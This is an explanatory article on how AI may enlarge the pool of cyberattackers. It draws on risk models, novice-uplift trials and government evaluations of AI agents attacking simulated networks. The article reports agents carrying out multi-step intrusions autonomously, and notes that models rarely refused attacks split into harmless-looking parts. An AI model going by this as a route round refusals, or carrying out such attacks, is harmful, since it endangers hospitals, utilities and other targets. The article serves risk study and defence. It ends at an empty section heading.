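# Does AI change cyber risk by widening the pool of capable attackers?

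## Skill, ability and the people who attack computer systems

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into computers or interfere with them, usually to steal information, extort money or stop something from working. For most of the history of computing, a serious attack needed at least one person who understood software and networks well. AI systems can now do much of the technical work. If they let untrained people carry out attacks that only experts could before, how much does the danger to hospitals, power plants and everyone else rise, if at all?

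Having more people who can attack computer systems does not necessarily lead to more attacks or more harm. A person may have a powerful tool but no wish to use it, or may break into a network without knowing what to do next. The people who run the network also have AI. The size of the effect is therefore an empirical question, and following the evidence requires some vocabulary.

### What happens in an attack

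An attacker generally starts by taking control of one account or machine. That first machine is rarely the one that matters, so the attacker explores the network and tries to gain wider permissions. The attacker can then pursue the final goal, such as copying files or running ransomware, which is malicious software that locks data so that the attacker can demand payment. Ransomware attackers often copy the data before locking it. Someone who gets stuck before reaching the goal may gain nothing, which is one reason experience has mattered so much.

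Attackers often get in by deceiving people. Security specialists call tricking somebody into giving up a password or sending money social engineering, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022) describes it as extremely common. The other main way in is through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it normally issues a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability only for customers who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the maker has a fix, named for the number of days the maker has had to deal with it.

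Finding a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no patch yet, takes skilled research, and buying one takes money. Many attackers use known vulnerabilities instead, because so many organisations are slow to install available patches. Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* reports that attacks generated with AI also often target known vulnerabilities, which demand less precision than unknown ones. A beginner with an AI tool therefore does not need to find a new vulnerability if the target has left an old one unpatched.

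The damage an attack can do depends on the kind of computer it reaches. Office IT handles information such as email, accounts and records. Operational technology (OT) means computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. In a hospital, office IT holds patient records, appointments and laboratory results, while OT controls the ventilation and backup power. Many medical devices fall partly into both categories, since they act on a patient's body and send data over the network.

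OT also tends to stay vulnerable for longer, because operators cannot easily restart a machine that keeps a turbine or a hospital ward running. In June 2026 the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about AI. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) warns that patching delays are especially risky in operational systems with long update cycles, now that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use.

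### Who attacks, and with what resources

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security sorts attackers by what usually motivates them. States pursue geopolitical aims, which may involve spying or quietly gaining access to systems they could disrupt later. Criminals want money. "Hacktivists" act for a cause, terrorist groups for ideological violence, and thrill-seekers for satisfaction. Insiders are typically disgruntled employees, and they are dangerous because they are already inside an organisation's defences.

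These groups overlap. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes criminals protected, and possibly directed, by a government, and criminal organisations staffed in part by state hackers earning money on the side. An attacker who uses a crude tool is not necessarily unskilled. Skilled groups sometimes use off-the-shelf software because it works and makes them harder to identify.

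Motive is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Much of the work on AI risk instead uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by RAND, an American research organisation, of how AI companies could prevent theft of their models. The scale has five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and each sets a rough ceiling on the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions.

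| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
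| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's own access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
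| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The scale grades operations, not people. Even an experienced hacker is running an OC1 operation when he or she launches indiscriminate attacks across the internet. RAND also warns that the levels are thresholds along a continuum, and that the definitions matter more than the labels and examples.

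A more serious limitation, for the question of unskilled attackers, is that the scale combines expertise, headcount, money, infrastructure and prior access into one number. AI can plainly supply some expertise, and perhaps some of the headcount, but not money or insider access. Someone who gets expert-quality technical work out of an AI system but has $500 and no infrastructure has no obvious place in the table. Other schemes keep these factors separate. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes one, a common format for exchanging threat information called STIX, which records an attacker's type and role separately from a seven-step grade of sophistication. RAND's scale has the advantage of being stated in people, months and dollars, so readers can work from the same definitions even when they disagree.

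*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million as OC3, the middle of the scale. The gang rents its ransomware from a developer, an arrangement called ransomware-as-a-service. Its members may specialise, with some adapting the malicious software, running the infrastructure or breaking into networks, and others negotiating with victims and laundering the cryptocurrency. Knowing more about computers would probably not help much with the negotiating.

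### Skill and ability

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the American security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) explains the worry about untrained attackers by distinguishing skill from ability, two words that people tend to use interchangeably. Skill is what a person knows how to do, and ability is what that person can get done with the tools available. Schneier writes that the two were the same for most of history and that computers have separated them.

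Schneier begins in 1998, when seven members of a hacker group called L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. He thinks this was partly bravado, but what they could do came from understanding the machines. He contrasts them with "script kiddies", the trade's contemptuous name for people who ran attack tools that others had written and had little idea how they worked. As those tools spread and improved, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier sees AI as a much faster version of the same process. He thinks most current models, not only the best ones, can carry out attacks automatically with little prompting. He adds that all of them do better when skilled people use them, so AI makes experts more capable too.

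The second half of the argument is about restraint. Many doctors could poison someone without being caught, and bridge engineers know where to put explosives, but few use their skills this way. Schneier's explanation is that the long training that gives people the skill also gives them a professional ethic, so people who get the ability without the training don't get the ethic. He also thinks developers can't simply leave the dangerous knowledge out of the models, because finding a vulnerability to repair it takes the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it.

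The first half of this seems right as history, but the second is less convincing for computer crime than for medicine. Ransomware gangs and moonlighting state hackers have plenty of skill, and no professional ethic has restrained them. If trained people already do much of the harm, the loss of that restraint among newcomers is a smaller change than the comparison with doctors implies.

Ability has run ahead of skill before, with mixed results. Hacktivists, terrorist groups and thrill-seekers often rely on widely available tools that need little technical skill, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security judged in 2022 that their actions often had no lasting effect on the target beyond its reputation, with occasional physical or financial damage. In the same document, the Centre also said that illegal online markets for tools and services had made cybercrime more accessible and let criminals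 run more complex campaigns. Packaged tools mostly caused nuisance when bored people used them, but they helped organised people who wanted money to build an industry. Schneier's distinction cannot settle which precedent AI will follow, and he offers no count of attackers or losses that would.

### Advice and action

How far an attacker's ability can exceed their skill depends on what the AI system does. A chatbot can explain an error message or draft a convincing email, but the attacker has to know what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and carry out the advice, so their skill still limits what they can do.

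An agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps by itself. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), a person using attack software built around such models supplies the goal, and the software plans how to reach it, using one tool after another and deciding from each result what to try next. It can do this to many targets at once. Agents matter more for beginners than a better chatbot would, because the user no longer has to understand each step or even see it. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much more a person can achieve with AI than without it, and an agent could in principle give a beginner a great deal of it.

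Adkins, Evron and Schneier wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (October 2025) that agents could chain together the parts of an operation. A year later this was routine enough to prompt official alerts. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It did not give a count or separate attempts from successful break-ins.

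According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), humans still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation, while machines do more and more of the work in between. The bulletin describes cases in which a group that Microsoft regards as aligned with the Chinese state went from selecting a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. These cases are good evidence that AI agents work, but little evidence of what beginners can do with them, because nobody doubted that this group could break into systems before.

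### Two expectations

Some expect AI to cause a large increase in harm. They argue that there have always been people willing to attack a hospital or a utility for money, a grudge or a cause who didn't know how, and that AI removes this obstacle. The Five Eyes agencies wrote that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors", and that the big changes are months away, not years. *Cyber chief* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), includes a forecast of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says the progress of the leading models changes the risk calculus for every organisation. They reason that even if most newcomers fail, enough attempts will produce some successes, and even one successful attack on a hospital could do serious harm.

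Others expect a much smaller effect. Newcomers may be weak attackers who break in and then make mistakes. Communications of the ACM reports experts' view that attacks still take precision, an understanding of the target and access to resources. Lack of skill may also never have been what held most people back. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked specialists which methods of stealing an AI company's research secrets were feasible at each level of attacker. The specialists judged several feasible even for OC1, including social engineering and the use of exposed passwords. These methods work mainly because of defenders' failures. The study concerned AI companies and rests on expert judgement, but other organisations handle passwords carelessly too. If amateurs could already get in this way and mostly did not bother, giving them more technical ability might change little.

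Defenders gain too, since a model that finds vulnerabilities can help to close them, but they may not gain as easily as attackers. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) cautions that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, but insists that they can still do much with it. Karadeglija's *'We are not doomed'* (2026) reports that the head of Canada's signals intelligence agency considers cyberattacks a growing part of ordinary life and sees no reason to panic.

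People who are less worried can point to what the agencies have seen so far. CISA found that agents had changed the speed and scale of attacks but neither the techniques nor the vulnerabilities. Martin (2026) reported in November, in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September but none that used a new kind of weakness, and that it judged the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. These findings are reassuring up to a point, but the typical attacker is someone who was already attacking. A tool that adds nothing to that person's abilities could still make a large difference to someone who had none, and familiar techniques are enough to shut down a hospital that has not installed its patches. Much of the disagreement is about people who may not have appeared in the agencies' caseloads yet: how many there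 are, how far they would get with an agent's help, and whether they would know what to do once they were inside a system.

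## How the number of attackers enters the risk

The harm that newcomers could do depends partly on how many of them there are. It also depends on how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage a success does. Risk analysts multiply these four numbers:

**expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success**

"Expected" means the average over many possible years, so a 1% chance of losing $1 billion counts as $10 million. Attackers vary too much for one set of averages to describe them all, so analysts do the multiplication separately for each group and add the results.

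### An invented example

This example uses invented figures to show how the formula works. A low-skill group has 1,000 people, who each try five attacks a year. One attempt in 100 succeeds, and each success does $100,000 of harm, so the group has 50 successes and does $5 million of harm a year. A skilled group has 100 people, who each try ten attacks a year. One attempt in ten succeeds, and each success does $1 million of harm, so this group has 100 successes and does $100 million of harm a year.

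Now suppose that AI helps the low-skill group alone. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| | Harm by low-skill group | Harm by skilled group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5 million | $100 million | $105 million |
| The low-skill group doubles to 2,000 people | $10 million | $100 million | $110 million |
| Its success rate rises from 1% to 10% | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |
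| It reaches targets where a success does $1 million of harm | $1 billion | $100 million | $1.1 billion |

Doubling the low-skill group adds only about 5% to the total harm, because each low-skill attacker does an average of $5,000 of harm a year, compared with $1 million for each skilled attacker. At those rates, 20,000 low-skill attackers would do as much harm as the 100 skilled ones. The 5% figure assumes that the newcomers are as capable as the existing low-skill attackers. If only one in 1,000 of their attempts succeeds, the extra 1,000 people add $500,000, or about 0.5%.

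A higher success rate and better targets change the total far more than extra attackers do. They also increase the harm each extra attacker causes. In the last row every low-skill attacker does $500,000 of harm a year, so going back to 1,000 attackers would remove $500 million, a hundred times what the extra 1,000 attackers added in the second row. Because the number of attackers and their ability multiply each other, neither always matters more.

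Realistically, the skilled attackers would have AI as well as the low-skill group. If it raised their success rate from 10% to 20%, they would do another $100 million of harm a year, even with no new attackers.

### How large the groups are

Estimates of the real numbers are rough. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI, gives estimates from a small survey for each of RAND's five levels of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5). It estimates that about a million people can manage OC1 operations and nothing higher, and that 10,000 to 100,000 can manage OC2. For the higher levels it counts organisations: 100 to 1,000 criminal gangs and similar groups at OC3, 10 to 50 states at OC4 and about five states at OC5.

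If these figures are roughly right, moving existing attackers up a level matters more than adding new ones at the bottom. Another 10,000 hobbyists would enlarge the OC1 group by 1%. If AI instead raised 10,000 existing hobbyists to the level of individual professionals, the OC2 group would grow by between 10% and 100%. AI could not do this alone, because the levels also depend on money and infrastructure.

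### When harm does not rise in proportion

In the formula, the second thousand successful attacks count as much as the first thousand, but they may do less harm because attackers may run out of new victims. Suppose that 1,000 successful attacks fall at random on 1,000 equal targets, and that hitting the same target again does no further harm. Because some targets are hit more than once, only about 632 are hit at all, on average. With 2,000 successes, the number rises to about 865, so twice as many successes produce only 37% more victims. The effect is very small when attacks are rare, and going from 10 successes to 20 still nearly doubles the number of victims.

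A formula with four fixed numbers doesn't capture how people react to attacks. In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an article by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, a reader named Fabien argued that extra attacks bring diminishing returns, because defenders spend more on security as their losses mount and because attackers have already used up the easiest targets. But he added that the number of attempts may soar if one kind of attack turns out to be very profitable. SaferAI's researchers agreed with both points.

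Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. An average loss of $100 million a year could mean losing $100 million every year or having a 1% chance each year of losing $10 billion, and a hospital or an electricity company would prepare for these very differently.

Suppose several people are trying to cause a disaster, and each has an independent 1% chance of succeeding in a given year. With ten such people, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so the chance of at least one success is about 10%. With 100 people it is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%, so a disaster can be likely even when each person nearly always fails. The chance does not keep growing in proportion to the number of people, because it cannot exceed 100%.

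This calculation assumes that each attacker succeeds or fails independently. But attackers who use AI may depend on the same model or the same vulnerability, and then they tend to succeed or fail together. At the extreme, the 1% could be the chance that one vulnerability they all need is still unpatched. The chance of at least one success would then be 1% whether there were ten attackers or 100, but if the vulnerability were unpatched, all of them would get in.

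In an intermediate case, each attacker has a 2% chance of success in half of all years and no chance in the other half. The average is still 1%, but at least one of 100 attackers succeeds in only 43% of years. The same arithmetic applies when the attackers are independent but nobody knows whether their chance of success is 2% or zero. When attackers depend on the same vulnerability or model, defenders can also stop many of them at once by patching the vulnerability or cutting off access to the model.

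Halstead and Righetti studied a real case of this kind. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next, so the attacker does not have to break into each one. They estimate that the WannaCry worm of 2017 did about $1 billion of damage and that NotPetya, later the same year, did about $10 billion. Both used exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, which a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April. The leak gave a rare capability to attackers who had not developed it, which is roughly what people fear AI will do. Individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, which suggests that many people would be willing to use such a capability.

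Halstead and Righetti asked security experts and experienced forecasters to imagine that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop exploits this powerful with three months of full-time work. By default, respondents were to assume the AI model was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it without its maker's supervision. Their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would do $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

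If these lone hackers are the OC2 professionals, a quarter of them is 2,500 to 25,000 people. That could easily multiply the number of capable attackers by ten or more. The respondents therefore seem to have expected the risk to rise by much less than the number of people who could cause it. They may have thought that most of those people would not want to release a worm. The survey is weak evidence, though, because each round had only 17 to 21 respondents.

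### A model with nine scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a SaferAI study from December 2025, is one of the first attempts to put numbers into the formula for a range of attacks. It estimates the yearly harm in nine scenarios at three levels of AI: almost no use of AI, the best AI of October 2025, and a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in two security benchmarks.

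| Level | Scenario | Risk with the best AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Tricking businesses into paying invoices to the wrong account | Up, by more than in any other scenario |
| OC2 | Stealing data with bought passwords and demanding money | Up |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Up |
| OC3 | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Up |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small business | Up |
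| OC3 | Ransomware against a large business | Down |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Up |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a much larger electricity company | Up |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Down |

The starting figures for small-business ransomware show how much guesswork goes into the number of attackers. The estimate starts with about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its developers. It assumes that about 200 of these are ten-person gangs, that 80 of the gangs target businesses of the right size, that 32 of those both steal and lock data, and that about ten of those get in through software vulnerabilities. The plausible range for this last number is one to 40 gangs. Ten gangs each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of harm per success, do about $102 million of harm a year.

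The 6.4% estimate rests on the assumption that the attacker must succeed at every step of the attack. Nine of the steps had chances of success between 50% and 90%, and multiplying those chances gives 6.4%. Having to complete many steps lowers a beginner's chances much more than a skilled attacker's. Somebody with a 50% chance at each of nine steps completes the attack about 0.2% of the time, compared with 39% for somebody with a 90% chance at each step. AI that gave a beginner moderate help at every step could therefore greatly increase their chance of completing the attack. But if it helped with eight steps and left the beginner with a 5% chance at the ninth, the attack could never succeed more than 5% of the time.

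Nine of the 43 security experts approached to estimate the effect of AI agreed to take part. They considered only the small-business ransomware scenario and estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. One benchmark used capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. The other used real vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor, discussed their reasons, and then estimated again.

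This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so the study used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, answered as five different security specialists, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible ones.

Monte Carlo sampling combined the estimates by calculating the result many times with randomly drawn inputs. For each run, the computer picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from a curve fitted to that expert's range, and multiplied the values. Many thousands of runs give an average and show how uncertain the answer is. Using the simulated experts' figures for small-business ransomware with the AI of October 2025, the middle 90% of results ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year.

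### Volume, efficacy and targets

The study measures uplift, or how much AI adds to what attackers can achieve, in three ways, each for a whole group.

- **Volume uplift** is the number of attackers times the attempts each makes with AI, divided by the same product without AI.
- **Efficacy uplift** is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it.
- **Target uplift** is the ability to move on to larger, richer or better-defended victims. It has no formula, and the authors looked for it by comparing attacks on small and large businesses and on small and large electricity companies.

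In the invented example, the low-skill group had a volume uplift of two and an efficacy uplift of ten. Its target uplift meant that each successful attack did ten times more harm.

Volume uplift was largest for invoice fraud by amateurs and data theft using bought passwords. Efficacy rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The evidence on target uplift was mixed. AI brought more gangs into attacks on small businesses but hardly any more into attacks on large ones. The number of attackers targeting large electricity companies rose relative to the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on the large companies increased less.

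The paper then measures how much each factor contributed to the change in risk. In the invented example, the dollar amount depends on the order of the changes. Doubling the low-skill group adds $5 million if it comes first and $500 million if it comes last. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, avoid this problem by averaging over every possible order. The paper applies them to the logarithm of the risk, which turns multiplication into addition, so each factor contributes the same amount in any order. By this measure, doubling the low-skill group accounts for 13% of the 200-fold increase in the group's harm, and the two tenfold changes account for about 43% each.

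Under this method, no single factor dominated in all nine scenarios. A factor that drove the increase in one scenario could be unimportant in another, or even reduce the risk, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest influence. AI also didn't consistently help low-skill attackers more than skilled ones, even though the largest increase was in the amateurs' invoice fraud. These results give little support to the idea that AI raises risk mainly by adding attackers, and they don't support the idea that it mainly makes existing attackers better.

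### How far to trust the results

Risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, but a rise in most of them was likely from the start because the study included only scenarios in which AI was expected to help attackers noticeably. The falls in the other two are also doubtful. The simulated experts cited the possibility that the AI of the time would mislead attackers or slow them down, but they also gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates, which lowered the averages for a purely statistical reason.

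The simulated experts are a bigger problem. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the humans predicted far larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed about the chance of success at each step but disagreed about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. The simulated estimates are therefore least reliable on the number of attackers, and eight of the nine scenarios depend on them. The human estimates are not necessarily right, since the humans also disagreed widely among themselves about quantities. Some of them thought that the main barrier to joining the ransomware trade was not technical.

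The study's "current" AI is also more than a year old. The best capture-the-flag result it used was 55%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Halstead and Righetti write that AI became dramatically better at developing exploits in 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, after both their survey and the SaferAI study. The hypothetical AI that solves every benchmark task is probably a better guide to the end of 2026 than the October 2025 setting. The study's estimates of total risk for that hypothetical AI are significantly higher, but also less certain, because the experts were guessing about systems that nobody had yet seen in use.

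Two other assumptions tend to make the risk look larger. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, as if its maker's safeguards did not work, and that defences stay constant. But the models may understate the worst outcomes, because the experts estimated average harm, and people find it hard to allow properly for rare catastrophes when estimating an average. SaferAI had not yet checked the models against real incidents when it published *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*.

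SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, but defends publishing them by pointing to a precedent in nuclear power. In 1975 a US government study, WASH-1400, made the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had found that apparently minor faults contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures that regulators worried about, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with such faults. With explicit numbers, critics can also see exactly which assumption they disagree with.

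The comparison with reactors is limited because attackers look for new weaknesses when defenders fix the old ones. Fabien thought it would be more accurate to ask experts directly how much damage they expected in a year, because they could then allow for the reactions of attackers and defenders. SaferAI's researchers replied that experts who answer such a broad question may each be imagining a different scenario. The researchers hope to try both methods. Halstead and Righetti used both and got broadly similar estimates of the size of the risk. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the respondents had all read a draft of the same report.

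For the question of unskilled attackers, the study's most important limitation is that it excludes scenarios judged unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, on the grounds that OC1 attackers are generally not able to do it. That may well have been true before AI, but people disagree about whether AI changes it. Both sabotage scenarios involve state-level attackers at OC4. The finding that low-skill attackers have no consistent advantage therefore rests on comparing amateurs who commit invoice fraud with states that attack electricity companies, and it does not show what would happen if amateurs attacked electricity companies too.

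The paper acknowledges that if no amateurs attack nuclear facilities today, calculating volume uplift would mean dividing by zero. Analysts would have to estimate the absolute number of attackers instead. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in 10,000 of the million hobbyists wanted to cause a disaster and that AI gave each of them an independent 1% chance of doing so in a year. That is 100 people, and the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. If only one in 100,000 wanted to, there would be ten people and the chance would be about 10%. Neither the share of hobbyists who want to cause a disaster nor their chance of success comes from data, and a tenfold change in either can make an unlikely disaster probable.

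## What AI lets an unskilled person do in tests

Researchers can estimate a newcomer's chance of success by giving beginners an AI system and a deliberately vulnerable network and counting how many break in. They can also test how far the AI gets alone. In 2025, chatbots helped beginners only a little. By the end of 2026, AI agents were taking over well-protected test networks with no human help.

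### Beginners with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, asked RAND to find out how much AI helps less skilled people attack computers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the resulting randomised controlled trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. It had 157 participants, some novices and some with a technical background. Only half could use AI, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Participants worked on three "attack chains", sequences of tasks that lead to an attacker's final goal.

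On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5 points. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced them.

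A trial of this size can detect only large effects, so this result doesn't show that AI had no effect. Suppose 40 novices had AI and 40 didn't, and 38% finished the easiest chain with it and 20% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data, would run from about −1 to 37 percentage points. It is even harder to tell whether novices gained more than technical participants. Under similar assumptions, the 13-point gap between the two groups' gains would have a margin of error of roughly 30 points.

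The trial was also too small to measure low success rates on the harder chains. About 78 people had AI, and even if none of them had finished, the true success rate among people like them could still be almost 4%. Halstead and Righetti put the number of hobbyist-level attackers at about a million, so 4% would be 40,000 people. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not turn most beginners into capable attackers, but it could not rule out that they did so for a few in every hundred.

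Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every task. A beginner who gets through the early steps but can't do a later one still fails, so onboarding alone adds few successful attacks. But it could add many attempts, and Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

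*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes a computer science student with no hacking experience who spent almost a year on security challenges with an early AI agent. The agent helped mainly by giving her an overview and a structure to follow. One case can't show how common this is. The student was also one of the paper's two authors and had about six years' experience running computer systems.

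Easier tasks can reveal smaller effects. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, covers eight attacks that a beginner might realistically try, each split into parts that look harmless on their own. Models from mid-2025 rarely refused to help with the parts. In 101 attempts by 38 novices, those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

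A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, found an effect in the same direction, but it was not significant. A person with AI code had an estimated 59% chance of outperforming a person without it (interval 46% to 72%), where 50% would mean no difference. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were probably too few. They also found that weaker participants gained most, closing on average 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this gain may be due to chance, because people who do badly on one attempt tend to do better on the next.

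The larger limitation is that the researchers had already divided each attack into steps. A real beginner would have to know which steps an attack needs and in what order, which is much of what attackers learn from experience.

### When the AI does the work

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after the trial, the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, running models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it plain requests that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process froze. The human participants, who had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, almost never solved the harder challenges.

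The two results are compatible because the person's job had changed. RAND's first study measured how well people could act on a chatbot's advice, while the retest measured what an AI agent could do when it did the work itself.

The models had also improved between the two studies, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from removing the person. A live competition gives better evidence. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 people, more than half with little or no security expertise, at a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. The participants could use an AI assistant, and the researchers ran autonomous agents on the same challenges in parallel.

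The human players were often the limiting factor. Beginners wrote vague requests, left out information the AI needed, and sometimes repeated a question in the hope of a better answer. The best agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and its AI use cost $96. But some beginners learned the concepts they lacked from the assistant as they went, and people who knew little about security but had a lot of practice with AI scored competitively.

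Results from another contest suggest that skill still matters when teams use AI agents. Hack The Box, a security training company, compared 120 teams using agents with 958 human-only teams in a competition in November 2025. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and elite teams up to 4.1 times as many, but less skilled teams had weaker outcomes. This was not a randomised trial, so the teams with agents may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to AI. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its own report, *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, is a briefing for people who run security departments.

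Both findings could be true. When a task is well within an agent's abilities, the user's skill hardly matters. When the task is slightly too hard, an expert can notice that the agent is stuck and redirect it, while a beginner can only tell it to try again. If so, skill still matters, but for a shrinking set of tasks. The RAND challenges were too hard for beginners with chatbots in late 2025 and easy for an agent a few months later.

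None of these studies gave a 2026 agent to untrained people and measured how far they got. RAND's researchers wrote the plain requests themselves, knowing that the challenges had solutions and what a solution looked like. A real beginner might give up during installation, although Sperisen and colleagues point out that chatbots can help with that. They think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". This inference from what the agent did is sensible, but nobody has yet observed it in a trial.

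### Attacking a whole network

Most security challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack may involve dozens of steps across many machines. TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* says that the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, concluded that AI could not yet carry out such an attack reliably. Agents lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors, though this assessment was soon out of date.

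AISI built a cyber range, a simulated network for testing whole attacks, called "The Last Ones". It represents a company's office network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete the range, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

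In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's range for industrial equipment. By the summer, the best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, were close to finishing "The Last Ones" on average, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

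Spending more on computing power also helps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Multiplying the computing power used in an attempt by a given factor raised performance by a similar amount each time, with no sign of levelling off. Even the largest attempts cost little by the standards of organised crime. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85. An attacker with the $1,000 budget of an amateur operation on RAND's scale could pay for 11 such runs.

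### How fast the tests are becoming too easy

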